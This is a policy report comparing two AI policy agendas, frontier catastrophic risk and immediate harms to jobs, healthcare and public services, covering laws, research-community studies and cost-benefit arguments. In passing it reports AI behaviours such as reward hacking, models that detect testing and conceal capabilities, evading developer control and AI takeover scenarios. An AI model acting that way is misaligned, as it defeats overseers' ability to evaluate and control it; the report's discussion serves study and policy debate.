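# Frontier AI risk and AI's immediate effects on jobs, healthcare and public services: two policy agendas compared

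## What the two AI policy agendas are and how they separated

AI policy consists of laws, standards and company commitments on how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate is between two agendas. The frontier agenda addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. It covers weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The immediate-effects agenda addresses how AI already in use affects jobs, healthcare, public services and rights. The AI safety research community is close to the frontier agenda, and the AI ethics research community is close to the immediate-effects agenda. Members of the two communities have disagreed publicly for about ten years over which problems should come first, and at times over which are real.

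### A rule about weapons and a rule about benefits

Two American rules from 2025 illustrate the difference. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53, the country's first law on the safety of frontier models. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists the dangerous abilities at issue, including helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, conducting a cyberattack, and evading the control of the developer or user.

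California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. In this report, catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars, so California's threshold is about 20,000 times lower in the number of people harmed and 100 times lower in financial damage.

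Almost six months before Newsom signed the bill, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum by White House budget director Russell Vought (2025), set the terms on which federal agencies may use AI. The memorandum mostly urges agencies to adopt more AI, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Agencies must test a system before they deploy it, keep adequate human oversight and, as the National Law Review reports, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions. PolicyRisk counts decisions on eligibility for benefits among the uses these safeguards cover, so someone whose disability payment stops because a program misread a form would have a way to contest the result.

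The Californian duty falls on the company that builds a model, even if the model has never hurt anyone. The federal duty falls on the office that uses a system, whether that system is a frontier model or a far simpler program. It applies when a person receives a consequential decision, meaning one that grants or denies them a job, medical care, a benefit, credit, housing or education.

The European Union put both concerns into a single statute, the AI Act. One chapter covers general-purpose models, and others cover high-risk systems, meaning those for use in listed sensitive areas, including hiring and access to essential services. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives a person harmed by such a system's output a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision. An explanation does not itself give the person an appeal, but they may need it to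 make one. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision when they do not know why a company or agency made it.

### The dispute from 2016 to 2023

Worry about very advanced AI is nearly as old as the field. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to early researchers such as I.J. Good, who warned in 1965 that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job, and speculating about more advanced AI came to threaten a scientist's reputation. Two developments in the 2010s revived the worry. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large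 amounts of data, suddenly began to work well, and in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In it he argued that a machine much smarter than people might have disastrous effects and that work on the problem should begin long before anyone could build one. His subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

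The backlash came in 2016, when Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that hand-wringing over catastrophic AI risk was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", especially discrimination. This distraction argument, that concern about catastrophic risk takes attention, money or legislation away from present harms, has recurred in every round of the dispute since.

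Crawford made a longer case in *Nature* that October with the legal scholar Ryan Calo. They argued that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI without an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them as having needed further care. Crawford and Calo also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software used by judges to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.

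A separate dispute that autumn was about timing. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had asked 193 fellows of the field's main American association when we would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

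The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and answered "more than 25 years". They pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence being close, and that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve work now, as climate change does. They added that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Bostrom had asked about it in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Etzioni answered that claims about risk should rest on data. Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because a survey about dates can show how distant most experts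 thought superintelligence was, but not that they were unworried.

Baum called the two sides "futurists", who held that attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term, and "presentists", who held that it should go to existing and near-term AI. Baum found that some futurists wanted to build a general intelligence because it was the field's long-standing ambition. Others started from the ethical principle that all human lives count equally, and reasoned that future lives vastly outnumber present ones. Baum noted that this principle moves some people to oppose racial bias but can lead others to pass over it in favour of the far future.

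The presentists also differed among themselves. They included Crawford and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng objected that nobody could do useful work on such a remote problem, a practical objection that implies no particular interest in issues like unfair sentencing software. Baum thought it more useful to distinguish researchers who develop AI for its intellectual interest from those who care about its effects on society, and he hoped that socially minded presentists and futurists would join forces.

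The two agendas had not visibly separated by March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked whether people should automate away all jobs, let machines flood the public sphere with propaganda, or "risk loss of control of our civilization".

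The first work cited in the letter's notes was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots". Margaret Mitchell, one of the four people who co-wrote it, criticised the letter, telling Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege". On 31 March, all four responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and accused the letter's writers of "fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data to build AI products, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

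Their statement goes too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of these harms. The letter's signatories had raised propaganda, and both documents reject leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders" and call for ways to tell synthetic media from real. The critics were right about workers and data, because the letter does not mention the people paid to filter models' outputs or the artists whose work companies had taken. Instead of a pause, Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted gig workers, migrants and others affected by AI to have a say.

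On the same day, the Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called discrimination, job effects and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and described present and future harms as "not mutually exclusive challenges". The institute, one of the best-known frontier groups, also pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, whose longest-standing part is about present-day uses.

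The letter did not lead to a pause, but the frontier agenda gained support. In May, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). In November, the British government hosted a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

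Journalists began calling this a schism. A commentary that OODA Loop excerpted objects that a schism breaks up something that was once whole. The word roughly fits computer scientists, since Baum's presentists and futurists both came out of early AI research. But the objection is sound for many of the critics of 2023, who came from the study of bias, fairness and the social effects of technology and had never belonged to the same group as the people they were criticising.

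### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

For most of this period people told the two sides apart by time. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the definitions then in use and found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" merged four separate questions. These were how advanced the AI being studied is, how soon its effects on society arrive and how long they last, how certain and well understood those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each question has a range of answers, and the same issue may be at the near-term end of one range and the long-term end of another.

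California's law applies to models that companies are building and releasing now, so a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is much closer in capability to today's technology than Bostrom's superintelligence is. People still class this case as a long-term risk.

Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the example of injustice from algorithms already in use, which could contribute to lasting and even irreversible inequality. They drew a plot with the timing of capabilities on one axis and the timing of impacts on the other, and placed their own research in the area for distant effects of present or soon-expected systems. They argued that researchers had neglected this area, partly because it fits neither the near-term nor the long-term label.

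The pneumonia program is a good example of an AI risk known with certainty. Investigators could find the error, identify the patients it endangered and explain how it arose. There is no comparable record of people losing control to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

Extremity means the scale of harm, which ranges from something near a single wrongly refused benefit up to human extinction. A faulty benefits program that serves a whole country is hard to place in this range, because it can do moderate harm to a great many people.

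Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that much of the hostility came from a trade-off between how certain a harm is and how extreme it is. Most of the largest conceivable harms have never been observed, and most of the best-documented harms are smaller. People who rank problems by scale will therefore choose different work from people who rank them by evidence, even if they agree on every fact. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure this difference. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited the quarrel over Etzioni's survey, in which the two sides argued about dates but really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk in advance.

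The labels also imply judgments about the two camps. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observed that "near term" can make people who work on bias sound short-sighted, while "long term" credits the other side with foresight. They also found "ethics" a misleading name for one camp, since longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. They argued that "safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it singles out, and that calling a discriminatory credit score "misaligned" is a euphemism. "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are best read as names for two communities, like party names, rather than as descriptions of what each one cares about.

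The old labels no longer describe the timing of the harms accurately. "Long-term" was a fair word in 2016, when none of Etzioni's 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and some researchers now expect catastrophic risk within the next few. Bristow and colleagues had already judged that failures of control might do significant harm within a decade. Discrimination, meanwhile, will not end soon, and a worker who loses a trade in mid-career may feel the loss until retirement.

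In Europe the order has reversed, with rules for general-purpose models taking effect before those for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and essential services. The general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

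## Why researchers and policy groups divide into two camps

The two agendas no longer differ clearly in timing, but the people who work on them still mostly belong to separate communities. This is partly because they disagree about AI, but also because they have usually trained in different subjects, learned to trust different evidence and found work through different employers and funders. They also differ in how often they meet people harmed by AI systems.

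### Two kinds of training

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into engineering tasks. One task was to prevent "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Problems like this suit people with a computer science background.

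AI ethics drew more on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff add sociology, economics and law-adjacent policy research to these influences. They say that worries about autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias drove the field's growth up to 2020.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often explain a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute it to institutions that carry old inequalities into software. The pneumonia program that Crawford and Calo described, which advised doctors to send asthma patients home, could illustrate either view. A safety researcher might notice that the program had learned from records in which good treatment hid the danger to these patients. An ethics researcher might ask how a hospital checks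 for such errors before it relies on a program. Both concerns would be valid, but the safety researcher would probably write about training methods and the ethics researcher about hospitals.

### How separate the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked keywords, and used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and linked any two who had written together. They left authors with only one paper out of this network.

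Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people from the same camp. They use this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves.

That is too strong, because the figure appears to ignore every link to a mixed author, and 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. All three percentages fit together if, for every 100 links between the camps, there are 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, with no mixed authors at all. (277 of 377 is 73.5%, 214 of 314 is 68.2%, and 491 of 591 is 83.1%.)

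The separation is real among people who keep to one camp. The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If they had picked co-authors from this group at random, about half of their links would have been within their own camp.

The evidence that the camps depend on a few people to connect them is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, that share was still 86.4%, because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in this network, whatever they study.

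A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, who are therefore less likely to be connected this closely to each other than to someone in safety. On this evidence, safety researchers form a fairly close network and ethics researchers a scattered one, a difference that the phrase "two camps" tends to hide.

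Sorting by keyword can distort all of these figures. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety. "AI regulation" is on the ethics list, so a paper about regulating existential risk could be classed as mixed. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model removed many of the papers that didn't belong, but the "safety" and "ethics" labels still depended on keyword counts. An author with twenty papers on fairness can be classed as mixed for using one safety term.

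A second study shows how much the number of safety papers depends on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, re-sorted 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and put only 27% of them in their own safety class. They classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The two teams agreed far more on ethics, at 81%. Roytburg and Miller found almost as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro, using an overlapping set of conferences, found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers.

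Neither definition is obviously the right one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simpler one that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harms from AI as AI safety. They argue that this definition, though appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. It would also make almost all of AI ethics safety research, leaving no division to measure.

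### What each camp studies and what it accepts as evidence

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences by title and abstract. They counted a paper as safety research only if it was about understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems, a definition they took from frontier developers' safety frameworks. By that definition, safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers narrowly overtook them in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

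The two groups of papers rely on different kinds of evidence, as these shares from Silva and Oduro show. A paper can use more than one kind.

| Evidence used | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers are several times more likely than safety researchers to study people or systems in use, but fewer than one in ten of their papers uses data from participants. At these conferences, most researchers in both camps study models and datasets, and people who have lost a benefit or a job because of a computer program rarely appear in either literature.

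Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety papers mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the coding rules. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so the high figure for ethics papers is unsurprising. They also did not count general references to "harmful content" or to catastrophic risk, so an abstract that warned only of a catastrophe would be recorded as mentioning no social harm. Still, the rules alone do not easily explain such a wide gap. Safety researchers tend to describe problems in terms of attacks and outputs, while ethics researchers tend to write about bias and the groups it affects.

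One result suggests that safety researchers are less preoccupied with doomsday than is usually assumed. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming by models, methods for controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up 35%. Another 19% were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% were about training models to behave as intended. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also found a good deal of practical work in an earlier review of safety research.

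Silva and Oduro coded each paper's main topic, not its author's reasons, so the 1.3% is not the share of safety researchers who care about catastrophe. Someone may study interpretability because they fear losing control of a future model. The study also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Its count does show that a great deal of safety research has uses that do not depend on any view about extinction.

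Whether a problem is treated as one of ethics or safety can depend on the vocabulary used to describe it. Silva and Oduro point to studies which found that toxic-language filters and alignment training, both used to make models safer, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. These studies were presented as ethics work, although safety measures caused the harm. Silva and Oduro, who argue that AI safety neglects racism against Black people, found no safety paper that named Black communities. However, they read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed discussion further into a paper.

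The camps disagree most about evidence for harms that have never happened. An environmental charity can measure water quality, but Campos and Schiff note that funders of work on extreme risks have few past events to learn from, and so must judge a grant by indirect signs and their own views about where AI is heading.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, interviewed members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation. The movement began largely by funding malaria nets and deworming pills, which were backed by evidence from trials. AI safety had no such trials, and its supporters relied instead on expected value, which multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability. By this measure, a small chance of protecting a vast number of future people can outweigh a near-certain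 benefit to people alive now. One interviewee, who still gave mostly to malaria charities, said that such figures were "kind of like magic numbers".

People who have learned to trust trials and audits will find this reasoning poorly supported, but people used to reasoning about unprecedented events will reply that a catastrophe can be audited only after it is too late to prevent it.

### How people enter AI safety

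Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, then at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They call the group an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared methods for deciding what is true.

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the AI safety community's forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and reads the community's research in the evenings. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can make such a decision feel urgent, and prizes can fund work by people without academic posts. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members then spread through companies,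 universities and policy organisations, which gives the community lasting influence on how governments think about AI. They looked closely at only this community, so they cannot show that it is more closed than the AI ethics community.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was close to Harvard's. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds MATS and similar programmes. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism of the field comes from a publication with close ties to it.

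These donors mattered because universities long regarded the subject as fringe. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that moving into AI safety would have meant losing funding and supporting fewer students. A graduate student who had doubted the technical arguments was persuaded by moral philosophy, after thinking about how much the welfare of future people matters. Open Philanthropy also changed its mind. Its later head, Holden Karnofsky, had declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute in 2011, partly because few established experts endorsed its mission. By about 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

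Many safety researchers publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum, instead of at the usual conferences, because peer review takes months and they expect newer models to be out by then. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the standard places. One answer, Transformer reports, was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Working this way is efficient, but it gives researchers from other traditions fewer chances to find safety researchers' mistakes.

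### How people come to work on harms already happening

Many of the founding works of AI ethics studied systems already in use. Silva and Oduro trace the field to studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, search engines and healthcare, where one program referred too few Black patients for extra care. Researchers then built institutions around this work, most notably the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Campos and Schiff also point to new jobs in companies and government, and to non-profit and for-profit organisations that specialise in "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI.

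Unions and welfare lawyers often took up AI because it had begun to affect their members and clients. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people could receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. People whose hours had fallen went to Legal Aid of Arkansas, where the lawyer Kevin De Liban took the state to court and won. AI also became an issue in the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, whose members feared for their pay and credits. The resulting contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

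Lawyers and unions learned about the problem from their clients and members, without needing a theory of AI, and this probably affects the remedies they ask for. A lawyer whose client has lost care wants notice, an explanation and an appeal, while a union wants a contract clause. An AI catastrophe has no victims to represent yet, so people who work on that risk mostly ask for duties on the companies that build the models.

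These routes overlap. Campos and Schiff stress that their descriptions of the two communities oversimplify many of the people in them, and that both communities worry about privacy, misinformation and job losses. Keyword sorting classed about half of the repeat authors in Roytburg and Miller's network as mixed, even if it exaggerates how many of them really work on both subjects.

### What published papers cannot show about policy staff

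The people who draft AI laws and agency rules rarely publish at machine learning conferences. Silva and Oduro classed only 28 safety papers as technical governance and policy, and 183 of the 4,226 ethics papers as governance and law. Of those 183, 25 were about AI in the public sector. Both their study and Roytburg and Miller's left out law journals, think-tank reports, testimony to legislatures and union agreements, where much of the policy work appears.

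Co-authorship is also a poor measure of political cooperation. A safety group and a union could support the same bill and share a lobbyist without ever writing a paper together, and two former co-authors could advise opposing sides of a committee. Roytburg and Miller say that the split carries over into global policy, but they support this by comparing a few prominent documents, which is much thinner evidence than their network of authors.

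Both camps appear to have reached policymakers. Campos and Schiff report that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include large sections on ethics, which they call an unusual success for a young field. They also say that funders of work on extreme risks moved quickly into policy after the release of ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, also moved into policy, becoming head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer.

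The AI safety community's influence on policy is harder to establish than its access to policymakers. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) treats a section on AI risks in a US Senate group's policy roadmap as a sign of the community's political relevance. The senators may have listened to that community, but intelligence officials or constituents could have raised the same concerns. Hiring records, meeting logs and interviews with legislative staff would be better evidence of who shapes policy than the roadmap or the conference papers.

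## The case for putting frontier risks first

People who want governments to put frontier risks first usually make four claims: the possible harm is vast, it may be impossible to undo, safeguards must exist before the dangerous system does, and too few people are working on the problem. Critics such as Gebru and colleagues trace this agenda to longtermism, but most of the case holds for someone who cares only about people alive today. It gives such a person a good argument for spending more on catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for ranking that risk above everything else or for halting AI development.

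### Scale, irreversibility, lead time and neglect

Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the scale of the risk in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed.

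The claim about scale does not depend on giving weight to future people, because a disaster that killed most of the eight billion people now alive would be the worst event in history.

One argument for putting frontier risks first is that some of the harm would be irreversible. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic, rather than existential, when it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows recovery. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, but nobody could learn from an extinction, so Grey and Segerie conclude that such risks call for prevention. This reasoning applies even if only people alive today count. Christiano argues that even a takeover that killed nobody would end human self-determination, and those who lived through it would not get it back. Counting future people makes the argument much stronger. A disaster that kills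 everyone is about a tenth worse than one that kills nine people in ten if only the living count, but many orders of magnitude worse if all possible descendants count.

One argument for putting frontier risks first is that safeguards take time to build, and nobody can be sure how much time there is. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the tools for slowing all developers together do not yet exist. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October interview.

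Christiano's main example is security. If a rival can steal a company's methods, the company cannot safely slow down, even when it sees its own models going wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so the fix could take all the time available. This argument does not depend on concern for distant generations, because the sooner the danger arrives, the more of its victims will be people alive today.

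Researchers can now study early forms of frontier risks in existing models, so Andrew Ng's old objection that the problem was too remote for useful work is much weaker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes models that can detect when someone is testing them and may then conceal their capabilities.

The argument that almost nobody works on frontier risks is weaker now than it was in 2020, and it has weakened more than the other arguments for putting those risks first. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. Since then, the governments of Canada and Germany have given 300 million Canadian dollars to a single safety organisation, LawZero, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer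 Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Safety papers have also overtaken ethics papers at the main conferences. The field is still small compared with the industry it studies. Bengio and colleagues expect this year's AI investment to exceed the GDP of one of the world's thirty largest economies.

### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermism is a poor basis for government policy because it would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then governments should accept extreme sacrifices now for even tiny reductions in that risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, so a democratic government could not sustain it.

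"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" applies the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and it considers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. Its proposed package includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and the paper assumes it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

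A catastrophe that killed five billion of at most nine billion people would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average across 330 million people. Agencies value a "statistical life" by what people will pay for many small reductions in risk that together save one life. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and this share alone exceeds the cost.

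Most of these choices make the conclusion harder to reach, since the calculation leaves out deaths in other countries and any catastrophe that kills fewer than five billion people. With the values that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs. The doubtful figure is the reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. They support it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This is a judgement, and if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the benefits in the conservative calculation would no longer exceed the costs.

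AI safety research and governance make up a small part of the package, at most $10 billion, and most of the rest goes to biosecurity. On the same assumptions, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by only about 1 in 65,000. But the evidence for the AI part is also the weakest, because there is no record of AI disasters on the scale of COVID-19. A pandemic that bad comes about once a century and costs enough to justify the pandemic measures by itself, so Shulman and Thornley can defend them without forecasting anything unprecedented.

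The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a far larger sum for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He explains that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones multiplies a 1% extinction risk by a life worth 180 years of consumption and by an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size. This gives about 1.8% of GDP a year. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even with no value placed on future generations. The exceptions mainly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

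For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $280 billion a year, or 28 times what Shulman and Thornley allow for AI over a decade. They priced a list of specific measures, while Jones estimated what safety would be worth if money could buy it. Jones's baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk is a guess, because nobody knows how much safety money can buy.

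Some measures are justified only by concern for future people. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges, which would save few of the people now alive but might let civilisation recover. They think governments should fund such measures only as far as citizens are willing to pay, and note that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. They argue that spending more would add little safety because governments would already have funded the most effective measures.

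These arguments support spending more on frontier risks, but they don't establish that those risks should come first. A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still rank below another that passes by more. Shulman and Thornley say their package saves American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules, but they don't compare it with measures such as auditing the software that decides who gets disability payments.

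### What advocates ask governments to do

Hinton wants frontier AI to go through something like the approval process for new drugs. Companies now release a model and deal with problems as they appear. Under his proposal, they would have to give independent assessors evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and founded LawZero, would start earlier, before training. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he asked that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. He also wanted licences, compulsory liability insurance, and a shared system for reporting incidents. The case for enforcement is fairly strong even without new science, since Bengio and colleagues found that existing methods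 could have prevented many recent incidents.

Christiano says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security. He admits that few people share this view.

Advocates differ most over limits on development. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down. Hinton has said that AI cannot and should not stop, but he has also backed calls to slow it, and in October he joined 400 scientists who want a global body for AI containment (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Bengio compares the controls he wants to those on nuclear arms. He told the Security Council that companies are racing by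 choice and could stop, though he would not count on it.

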